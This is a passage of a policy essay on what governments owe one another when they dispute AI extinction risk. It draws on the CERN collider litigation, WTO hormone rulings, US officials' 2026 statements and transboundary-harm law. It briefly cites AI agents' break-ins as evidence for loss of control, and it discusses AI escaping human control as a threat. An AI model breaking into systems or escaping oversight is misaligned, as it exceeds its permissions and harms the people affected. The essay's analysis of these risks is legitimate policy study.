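She could not meet that duty by challenging the government to prove her wrong. The judges said that reasonable doubt requires engaging with the counterarguments at an adequate technical level, without contradicting well-tested knowledge in the field. She had relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges also refused to accept a chain of causes that had been devised for one project and could not be checked independently. Otherwise anyone could stop any research by composing a suitable warning, and officials could no longer tell serious warnings from prophecies.

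The judges left the weighing of disputed science to the government, which must consider every defensible view but need not act on each one, and did not themselves find that the collider was safe. In the evidence before them, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, and most physicists who had studied the question thought the models had been refuted. The judges treated the remaining doubt as a "residual risk" that citizens must bear in a society that does research. In later proceedings, a court in North Rhine-Westphalia also relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports to rule out a hazard, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

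The complainant had objected that her government adopted the majority view without checking it. A government can reasonably rely on the majority view when the evidence consists of cosmic rays and stars, which scientists anywhere can study. That would be less reasonable if the evidence were in the builder's files, as much of the evidence about AI models is.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that high stakes lower the bar for taking a claim of danger seriously. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal 1986 launch without large statistical trials to cite. The usual objection is Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, you should give your wallet to a stranger who threatens to cause some astronomical harm unless you do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from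 tiny. But the outcome then depends on the size of the claimed probability, which B disputes, and a mugger can always claim a larger one. The German rule handles the mugger better because it rejects his claim if he cannot explain how he would carry out the threat.

### When the safety argument is wrong

The judges let the government rely on CERN's argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what follows if an argument like that contains a mistake. When a report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability is:

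P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the report's argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The calculation is then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

The answer is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure would barely change the answer. Mangano, one of CERN's 2008 authors, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), also by Johnson. By this formula, his listeners should have treated that figure much like one in a billion.

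One in a thousand is a plausible guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals apply. Physicists had also made a mistake about an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State. Its safety report relied on the fact that planets and stars had survived cosmic rays. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. They corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion held.

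Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to CERN. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiments, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the part of the risk that comes from mistakes in the safety argument would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to study the question.

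Nobody knows how likely a disaster is if a safety argument is flawed, so the outcome of a dispute depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ord and colleagues place the burden on those who want to run the experiment, and the German judges placed it on the person who warned against it. The judges have a point, because a mistake in the proof that a bridge will hold does not make the bridge likely to fall. But a safety argument can be flawed because it misses a danger that nobody has thought of. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

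Several independent arguments give the best protection against an error in any one of them. CERN's reasoning had roughly three layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to stay neutral. If both expectations were wrong, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. If each layer had a one in 1,000 chance of failure and the layers were fully independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the same small group of physicists wrote about all three, so the layers may not be independent. If one failure made each of the others 10 per cent likely, the chance would be one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

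Critics replied that by this reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, since no argument that pencils are harmless is infallible. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if the pencil stays in the hand, so the two risks cancel out. Their position is close to that of the German judges, because it requires a plausible mechanism for one choice to look more dangerous than the other.

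For A and B, the formula affects extreme estimates most. Suppose each government allows a 10 per cent chance that its own argument is flawed, and puts the risk at 1 per cent if it is:

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Estimate allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| One in a million, as B's ministers might say | 0.1% |
| 10%, as A's ministers say | 9.1% |
| 99%, as a confident pessimist might say | 89% |

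B's revised figure is more than three times the break-even point of 0.03 per cent for the $100 billion rule discussed earlier. B could choose a lower figure for the case where its argument fails, but it would have to justify that figure too. The authors also advise assessors to split into a blue team that estimates the risk and a red team that tries to demonstrate it. B's scientists would fit naturally on the blue team and A's on the red team.

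### Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef

The German complainant wanted a government to regulate, whereas in the beef dispute a government had already done so. Farmers in North America gave cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, now part of the European Union, banned the use of these hormones and the import of meat from treated animals, on the grounds that hormone residues might cause cancer. The United States and Canada denied that it had good reason for the ban and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

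In effect, WTO members had already promised to justify such rules to foreigners and had agreed on what kind of justification would be enough. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) took effect in 1995 and covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Article 5.1 requires governments to base these measures on an assessment of the risks. Article 2.2 forbids them to maintain a measure without sufficient scientific evidence, except where Article 5.7 allows it. The aim is to stop governments from using health as a pretext for protecting their own producers. Prévost argues in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* that the duties also reflect parts of the rule of law, such as legal certainty and freedom from arbitrary decisions.

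A first panel ruled against Europe in 1997. In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which reviews panels' legal reasoning, agreed that the ban broke the rules but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. Several of its holdings favour governments that regulate:

- **Burden of proof.** The panel had wrongly told Europe to justify itself from the start. The complaining state must first make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if nobody answers it, and only then must the other side reply.
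- **Level of protection.** Each member may decide how much risk to accept, even if an international standard is less strict. Norway, which took part as a third party, gave the example of one state that tolerates hardly any deaths from a substance and another that accepts one death per million people a year.
- **Size of the risk.** Science can never prove that a substance will harm nobody, and this purely theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk to assess. Beyond that, a government need not show that the risk reaches any minimum probability. It can also consider risks "in the real world where people live and work and die".
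- **Minority science.** Governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion, but they may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when lives are at stake.

The Appellate Body also told panels not to redo a government's risk assessment from scratch or defer to it completely. This gives governments less discretion than the German judges did, perhaps because a WTO panel has to settle a dispute between two governments.

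### Why Europe still lost

A measure must have a rational relationship to the risk assessment behind it, and Europe's did not. Several of its reports assessed the hormones as growth promoters in cattle, but they concluded that the meat was safe if farmers followed good practice. Europe also cited monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and articles by individual scientists. These showed that such hormones can cause cancer in general, but none examined the residues left in meat from treated cattle. There was almost no evidence on one of the six hormones.

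One of the panel's advisers, Dr Lucier, estimated that of the 110,000 women in every million who would develop breast cancer, one would do so because of meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body applied his rate to all 371 million people in the European Union and noted that up to 371 of them might get cancer. About half that number would be closer, since his estimate covered only women. But the estimate did not come from his own research on hormone residues in meat, so it could not outweigh the studies that did address them. A risk of one in a million might have been enough if such research had supported it.

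European officials welcomed the passage on minority scientists in a statement that the University of Reading keeps online, but they did not lift the ban by the WTO's deadline. On 26 July 1999 the United States and Canada suspended trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and CDN$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. These sums matched the trade the two countries had lost, according to *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, a note from the American Society of International Law. Europe could keep a ban it had failed to justify if it accepted the loss of these concessions.

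### Acting before the evidence is sufficient

Europe had also appealed to the precautionary principle. Under its mildest form, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to do nothing about threats of serious or irreversible harm. A much stronger form forbids an activity until somebody has shown it to be safe, which is roughly what the German complainant wanted. Sunstein, the legal scholar who proposed incompletely theorised agreements, objects that the strong form forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. B's ministers would say that a worldwide limit is also risky, since a tyrant might cheat on it.

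Europe called the principle a rule of customary international law, Canada an emerging principle and the United States merely an "approach". The Appellate Body declined to choose. It held that the principle "finds reflection" in Article 5.7 but cannot override the duty to assess risks. Article 5.7 turns precaution into a permission with conditions. Lang (2008), in *SPS Provisional Measures*, quotes its opening words, which let a government act "provisionally" where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". To rely on it, a government must meet four conditions:

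1. There is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The government bases its measure on the relevant information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Europe did not invoke Article 5.7 in the 1998 case, so it had to defend its ban as a permanent measure. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body clarified that the article applies when scientific evidence is insufficient, not whenever scientists are uncertain. A country therefore cannot rely on it if scientists have studied a question thoroughly and remain uncertain.

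In 2006 a panel ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina about Europe's handling of genetically modified crops. It found that Europe had unduly delayed approvals through a general moratorium, and that several member states had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. Article 5.7, which covers cases where scientific evidence is insufficient, did not justify the national bans because Europe's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops. So a government cannot claim insufficient evidence when its own experts have already done an adequate study, and it cannot avoid justifying a decision by delaying it.

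Europe had meanwhile commissioned new studies and recast most of the hormone ban as provisional. It then challenged the sanctions, which its opponents had kept. In *United States* (2008), its report on the appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body made Article 5.7 easier to use. It said that evidence that was once sufficient can become insufficient if new findings from a qualified and respected source call the old conclusions into question, even if they do not overturn them. A government that wants more protection than an international standard provides may also find the evidence insufficient for its purpose when others do not. The Appellate Body added that a panel should ask whether a government's assessment is coherent and meets the standards of reputable science, not whether it is correct.

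The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated Europe unfairly by consulting two experts who had taken part in the international assessments that Europe was contesting. It did not settle whether the new ban was lawful, so Europe kept the ban and the United States could keep its sanctions. In May 2009 the two sides reached a deal that did not require either to change its view on whether the hormones cause cancer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, Europe opened its market to more American beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States suspended its retaliatory tariffs on certain European goods.

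### What these rules would ask of A and B

The AI catastrophe claim would probably pass the coherence test that the German complainant failed in the collider case, so that case is a poor precedent for sceptics who want to dismiss it. Proponents of the claim have published their reasoning and answered objections, and nobody devised it to block a single project. Its weak point is the last step of the argument, which nobody can yet check independently.

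Once a warning passes that test, the German rule is demanding for B, because scientists would have to exclude the catastrophe for practical purposes. B has no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, since no natural process has run the equivalent of a hundred thousand superintelligent systems and left the Earth intact. B also can't say that most researchers consider loss of control refuted. The judges would still leave the choice of precautions to the government. Their rule describes what a state owes the people it protects, so A's citizens could use it against their own government and B's citizens against theirs, but A's ministers could not use it against B.

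Under the beef ruling, A could set its own level of protection and rely on Hinton and Bengio even if most of their colleagues disagreed. It would not have to show that the risk reached 10 per cent or any other figure. But A would risk losing for the same reason Europe did. General arguments about superintelligence, like general studies of hormones and cancer, concern the right kind of harm but don't show that the measure in question addresses it. To defend a limit of 10²⁴ operations, A would need an assessment of what models above that size might do and how much the limit would reduce the danger. Forecasters have hardly begun to produce such an assessment.

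A provisional limit under a rule like Article 5.7 would be easier to defend. Scientists have studied present models extensively, but nobody can yet adequately assess the risk of extinction, which is the situation the article covers. A would have to pay for research that might prove it wrong and review the limit by a certain date. The draft treaty would only partly meet this standard, because it provides for regular reviews but sets no end date. B should also ask what a "reasonable time" means, because the Europeans first legislated against the hormones in 1981 and were still defending a ban in 2008.

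### Where the comparisons fail

CERN assessed the risk of its own collider and found none. AI companies also design most of the tests of their own models, but some of their senior staff say the work could kill everyone. A developer's own view of the risk should not settle the matter, whether it is reassuring or alarming. The Appellate Body objected to experts reviewing assessments they had helped to make, and that objection would also apply to CERN's theorists and to AI company staff who judged their own tests.

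All the parties to the beef dispute had accepted its rules before they knew who would win. B has signed nothing comparable about AI, so A cannot accuse it of breaking a duty to act on a respectable minority's warnings. But the SPS Agreement is a working example of what A and B lacked at the start, a standard for admitting claims of risk that neither government had tailored to their dispute. The members who wrote it did not have to agree about hormones. Even so, the loser kept its ban and accepted sanctions, which arbitrators could base on the value of lost beef exports. A treaty on AI could not rely on the same remedy, because no payment could compensate for extinction.

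Neither tribunal had to decide whether one country may restrict what people do inside another. Europe closed only its own market to the beef, while American farmers kept giving hormones to cattle and Americans kept eating the meat. The German complainant wanted her government to press for a vote in an organisation it had helped to found. A's limit, by contrast, would apply inside B's laboratories. A could refuse to buy B's models, as Europe refused the beef, but that would not protect A from the danger.

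A country's right to choose its own level of protection works for beef because each country can eat differently. When a danger crosses every border, a country that insists on almost no risk decides for the others as well, and so does a country that accepts a risk the others reject. The WTO's rules do not settle whose choice should prevail, which depends partly on states' duties to prevent harm across their borders.

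## The US government's refusal: what those who reject the risk owe in return

A government that accepts a danger that could cross every border accepts it for other countries too. In September 2026 the United States, which has most of the world's largest AI supercomputers, refused to accept the catastrophe claim as grounds for regulating AI. So far the question has mostly been what A owes B. The US government is in the position of B's ministers, and people in countries with no large AI projects can ask what it owes them.

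### What Washington said and did

On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He worried that the country would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win in AI, and estimated its lead over China at about a year.

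Four days later he wrote on Truth Social that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that he compared the alleged hoax to the investigation of his campaign's links with Russia. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He came closer to an argument on 21 September, when he objected that "the same people" had predicted everyone's death before, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

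In an interview on 14 September, Vice President Vance said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life and worried much more about privacy and inequality. He also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted protection from competition law (Arvinte 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*, citing the New York Post). Later that week he told AI companies that if they were building a Frankenstein's monster they should stop, not ask the government for rules (Antena 3, *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă*, citing the Guardian). At the end of the month he said of Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, "that's just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* adds that he did take hacking seriously, and wanted to rely on competition and product liability before creating "a massive new regulatory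 regime".

He was speaking after a White House meeting on 29 September at which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered officials to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Under the accord, each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The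 Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also mentions a June order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. By 16 October the force had started work and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the 120 days run from that date, the report is due in mid-February 2027.

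Meanwhile, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on an AI safety channel at a summit in late September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

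Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency said Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

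In December Vance warned that AI might turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country and create extreme inequality, according to Nakanune.ru's *Вэнс* (2026). On 3 December officials and the accord's signatories agreed that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and "aim to" have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

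### The European position

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said on 11 September that the world needed global rules. She pointed out that European law already requires companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but that most other places have no such law. The American ambassador to the European Union, Andrew Puzder, said the same day that his government would not let anyone regulate American companies so heavily that the United States could not outpace China (Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*).

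On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed the call to slow frontier AI development and said she would invite the leading AI companies to discuss it. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Her argument defers to the developers without assessing their claims. Their warnings are a good reason to investigate, but if the EU wants to bind American companies, it owes them a stronger justification than that some of their own executives are worried.

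### Unreal, worth running, or unavoidable

American officials gave different reasons for refusing, often in the same week. Trump's "hoax" and Vance's remark about Skynet both dismiss the danger as unreal. But The Week reports that Trump also told reporters AI was "going to be more good than bad", which is a reason to accept a risk, not to deny it. He, Puzder and House Speaker Mike Johnson also all said that the United States must not lose its lead over China. The government website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence".

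Evidence about how models behave could persuade an official who thinks the danger isn't real, but it would do less to persuade one who already accepts a small danger for the sake of growth and better medicine. The second official must have some idea of the danger's size to know that the benefits outweigh it, so others can reasonably ask him what it is.

An official who objects to slowing AI development only because of China should be willing to slow down if China verifiably did the same. Trump may doubt that anyone could verify it, and that doubt is reasonable, since by his own estimate China would need only about a year of undetected work to catch up. But the doubt is a reason to fund better ways of verifying a limit. He has opposed global rules without saying whether he would accept verifiable ones.

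Vice President Vance's advice is also in tension with President Trump's aims. If American companies stopped building anything they considered a monster, some would have to abandon the race Trump wants them to win. Vance puts the whole responsibility on companies, but if one company stops alone, its rivals can continue.

The argument from China also doesn't justify the risk to people in other countries. Suppose a country of 50 million people trains no large models. If its government asks Washington and Beijing why they are risking its people's lives, each can point to the other. That may explain why both continue, but it gives the country's people no reason to accept the risk.

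### What is done to those who object

Under the presumption against coercion, those who want a rule must justify it to sceptics who have not agreed to it. But without a rule, companies may build systems that other people think could kill them, and those people have not agreed to that either. Either way, some people have to live with other people's judgement of the evidence. If the sceptics' objection creates a duty to give reasons, the believers' objection should create one too, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

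A limit may differ from a risk in that only the limit coerces people. Coercion matters to public reason theorists because officials who coerce claim authority over others, whereas a company that trains a model claims no authority over C's citizens. Coercion makes A's burden heavier, especially if A threatens to bomb data centres. But if the project kills C's citizens, it matters little to them that the company claimed no authority over them.

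A limit on AI is certain to impose burdens, while the harm from having none is only possible. That difference affects how much each side has to justify, but it doesn't remove the need to justify risking deaths. Governments recognize that need when they license reactors or chemical plants.

How much the sceptics are asking C to accept depends on the probability. The table assumes that C's people value a statistical life at $10 million, and it spreads the danger evenly over thirty years:

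| Chance that the foreign project kills everyone in C | Expected deaths | Average yearly risk to each resident | Value to each resident of removing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 million | 1 in 300 | $1 million |
| One in a thousand | 50,000 | 1 in 30,000 | $10,000 |
| One in a million | 50 | 1 in 30 million | $10 |
| One in a billion | 0.05 | 1 in 30 billion | 1 cent |

Expected deaths are an average. A one-in-a-thousand risk that everyone dies means that 999 times out of 1,000 nobody does. Still, if a government let a factory open with 50,000 expected deaths across the border, few would accept its reply that it had no concerns.

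*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, offers a rough comparison. It suggests that an industrial hazard should not expose a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and that risks below one in a million a year are broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A's estimate of 10 per cent is over thirty times the upper limit, and B's one in a million is well below the lower one. One in a thousand falls in between, so the operator could go ahead but would have to show that it had reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. These limits were meant for accidents that kill a few people, so they are probably too lenient for extinction.

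### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to compare the two burdens. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. People object to a principle on their own behalf, and their objections are compared one by one, not added together. In his best-known example, a technician, Jones, is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as serious as Jones's.

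On this approach, each resident's complaint is their own one in a thousand chance of dying, which would be just as serious in a country of five people. The 50,000 expected deaths don't count, and neither does the number of researchers a limit would frustrate.

Scanlon's readers disagree about how probability affects a complaint. If a one in a thousand chance of death counted as heavily as certain death, it would be wrong to fly an aeroplane over a town, since it might crash into someone. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should weigh each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, so people have weaker complaints about unlikely harms. This view is more sensible, but it makes the strength of C's complaint depend on the probability of harm, which C and Washington dispute.

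One can avoid that circle by asking which principle should govern people who disagree about a danger. If the principle forbids any project that others fear, a builder could reasonably object that it gives the most anxious person in the world a veto. If it lets builders do whatever they consider safe, C's citizens could reasonably object that the only people judging whether the project will kill them are those who profit from it. A third principle would let the builder proceed only after examining the danger, publishing the result and answering serious objections. A builder could object to the extra work, but that objection is weak compared with the other two.

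The third principle applies regardless of who is right. A landlord who is told that a flat smells of gas should check before telling the tenants to go to bed, even if there turns out to be no leak. Similarly, the US government could be right about extinction and still owe C an account of how it reached that view.

### Whether a risk that never comes true wrongs anyone

If a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire, most people would say he wronged the stranger. Philosophers find it surprisingly hard to explain why, because the stranger never finds out and is no worse off.

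Heidi Hurd, a legal philosopher, has argued that people have rights against harm but none against mere risk. On her view, training a model that turned out to be safe would violate nobody's rights. John Oberdiek replies in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk takes away safe options. Someone who lays a trap on one of several paths narrows a walker's choices even if the walker takes another path. His account fits extinction well, because nobody could move away from a machine able to kill everyone, as they could from a neighbour's factory.

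But a right against all risk would forbid most ordinary activity. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and people with colds endanger the elderly. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, suggests in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that people have a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. For example, pedestrians can accept the risk from cars because they also receive deliveries and ride in ambulances.

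Trump's claim that AI will do more good than bad is most defensible in this form, because C's people might gain new medicines from American laboratories. But by the table's figures, a one-in-a-thousand risk would be worthwhile for them only if each resident received benefits worth about $10,000. An American official who relies on the benefits should therefore be able to say how much of them C will get. So far Trump has mostly talked about American growth and security.

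### The law of harm across borders

International law already requires states to follow something close to Scanlon's third principle, at least for pollution and dangerous industry. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. The United States brought the case and won. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let anyone use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, provided that there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible although the polluter was a private company, so a government cannot escape responsibility on the ground that it merely left its AI companies alone.

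The tribunal dealt with damage that had already happened. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that codifies international law, adopted articles on preventing harm from lawful but hazardous activities. They cover activities with a high probability of significant harm across a border or a low probability of disastrous harm. A state that hosts such an activity must assess the danger, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them. A state that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds to fear harm may ask the host to notify it, and must document those grounds. If the host replies that it has no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons and, if asked, hold consultations.

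This procedure suits C and Washington well. It requires both to put their reasons in writing, without requiring C to prove that the danger is real or Washington to stop. A post calling the danger a hoax would not be enough.

In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The judges said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. They found that Uruguay had broken its duty under a river treaty to inform a joint commission and notify Argentina before authorising the mills. But they rejected Argentina's argument that the precautionary approach put the burden of proof on Uruguay, and they refused to order the operating mill dismantled because Argentina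 had not proved that it caused unlawful pollution.

So a state can be right that its project is safe and still wrong another state by leaving it out. The judges went further in 2015, in a case Nicaragua brought over a road that Costa Rica had built beside a river on their border. They ruled that Costa Rica had breached its duty by not assessing the risk before building, even though Nicaragua had not shown that the road did significant harm. A state therefore cannot avoid the duty to assess by assuming that its project is safe.

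None of this binds Washington directly on AI. The commission's articles are not a treaty, although courts treat parts of them as general law. They cover harm through "physical consequences", and lawyers could dispute whether that includes an AI system that spreads through computer networks. The judges in the Pulp Mills case also let each state decide what an assessment should contain, so Washington could formally comply with a thin one. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so C would probably have nowhere to sue.

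### Objections to the duty

Vance could say that nobody can prove a negative, and that he has seen no evidence of the danger. The harder people have looked for evidence, the more its absence should reassure us. Suppose that C's scientists put the danger at 10 per cent, and that a thorough search would find warning signs 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and never if it were not. If the search found nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 2 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real danger, they should lower it only to about 9 per cent. The US government does not have to prove that AI is safe, but it can describe what it looked for, as CERN's physicists did when they compared the collider with cosmic rays.

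Trump's point about failed prophecies similarly counts against anyone who said AI would have killed everyone by now. They were wrong and deserve less trust. But Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, so it has not failed yet. And because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, people can only ever list the failed ones.

A philosopher in the tradition of Gerald Gaus might object that liberty is the default, so only those who interfere with others have to justify themselves. One answer is that endangering people also interferes with them. Another is that, in Gaus's own theory, people are at liberty where no rule is justified to everybody, and a rule is eligible if everyone would prefer it to having no rule. Without a rule, B is free to train whatever it likes, but no rule forbids A from sabotaging the project either. Both should therefore prefer a rule that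 obliges builders to assess dangers and answer objections.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people may forbid an activity that is too risky but must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Likewise, a country that wants another to give up large training runs might have to compensate it, perhaps with medicines or access to existing models. Hardly anyone campaigning for a limit has proposed an amount.

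States are also sovereign equals, so C cannot give Washington orders, and Washington can say that it answers only to its own voters. But C's people are equals too, and nobody in Washington represents them. The commission's articles are consistent with both points, because the host state makes the final decision but must explain itself first. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel and the refusal to sign in Paris concerned who may judge or what a declaration should contain. Neither gives Washington a reason to withhold its own assessment.

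The last objection is that anyone could burden a rival by inventing catastrophes. China might demand an assessment of every American laboratory and use the replies to steal secrets. The articles guard against some of this, because the state making the request must document its grounds, and the host may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting its industrial secrets. The host can also give one answer to many complainants, as CERN did. In any later negotiation, the two states must also consider what standards the complaining state applies to its own projects, so a government running similar projects in secret would have a weak case.

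### How plausible a claim has to be

Governments still need a threshold for which claims they must answer, or they would spend their time answering baseless ones. The threshold can't be a fixed probability, because the parties dispute the probability. Courts and regulators have usually looked at the quality of the claim, and three conditions seem enough to create a duty to answer: others can follow the proposed mechanism, some qualified people with no stake in the dispute take the claim seriously, and evidence supports at least part of it. Public alarm alone is not enough, as the poll about an alien invasion showed.

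The AI catastrophe claim passes the test of having a credible mechanism, which the complaint about the collider would have failed. The agents' break-ins are evidence for part of the claim, and independent academics as well as company staff take it seriously. Washington's own conduct also suggests that the claim is credible. Officials who thought losing control of AI was pure invention would have no reason to ask companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models, or to agree with Beijing that humans must take part in major military decisions.

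B's counterclaim, that a tyrant might cheat on a worldwide limit and gain permanent power, probably passes as well. The mechanism is easy to follow, and historians know of many governments that cheated on arms treaties. So A owes B an assessment of that danger before asking for a limit, just as B owes A an assessment of its own projects.

How much a state must do should depend on the cost. Suppose an assessment of a large project costs $10 million and leads to changes that remove a hundredth of the extinction risk. If we value each of the world's eight billion lives at only $1 million, the assessment is worth its cost when that risk is above about one in eight million. B's ministers put the risk at one in a million, so they should accept the assessment on their own figures. They would not accept the $100 billion rule discussed earlier, which needed a risk of about 0.03 per cent. Someone who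 puts the risk at one in a billion could refuse even the assessment, but they would be claiming to know a great deal about machines that nobody has built.

### What the three governments have done

A state that rejects the catastrophe claim could discharge its duty without conceding anything about extinction. It would publish an assessment of the danger, say what evidence would change its mind, let outsiders evaluate the most capable models, and tell other states about serious incidents. By December 2026 Washington, Beijing and Brussels had each done some of this:

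| Duty | Washington | Beijing | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment | Report due in February 2027 | Backed the International AI Safety Report of 2026 | Backed the same report, and makes companies assess loss of control |
| Say what evidence would change its mind | None named | None named | None named |
| Allow outside evaluation | Voluntary testing before release, and auditors whom the companies hire | Talks with Washington on good practice in testing | The Commission has legal power to evaluate models |
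| Tell other states of incidents | Direct channel with Beijing agreed | Direct channel with Washington agreed | Companies report to the Commission |

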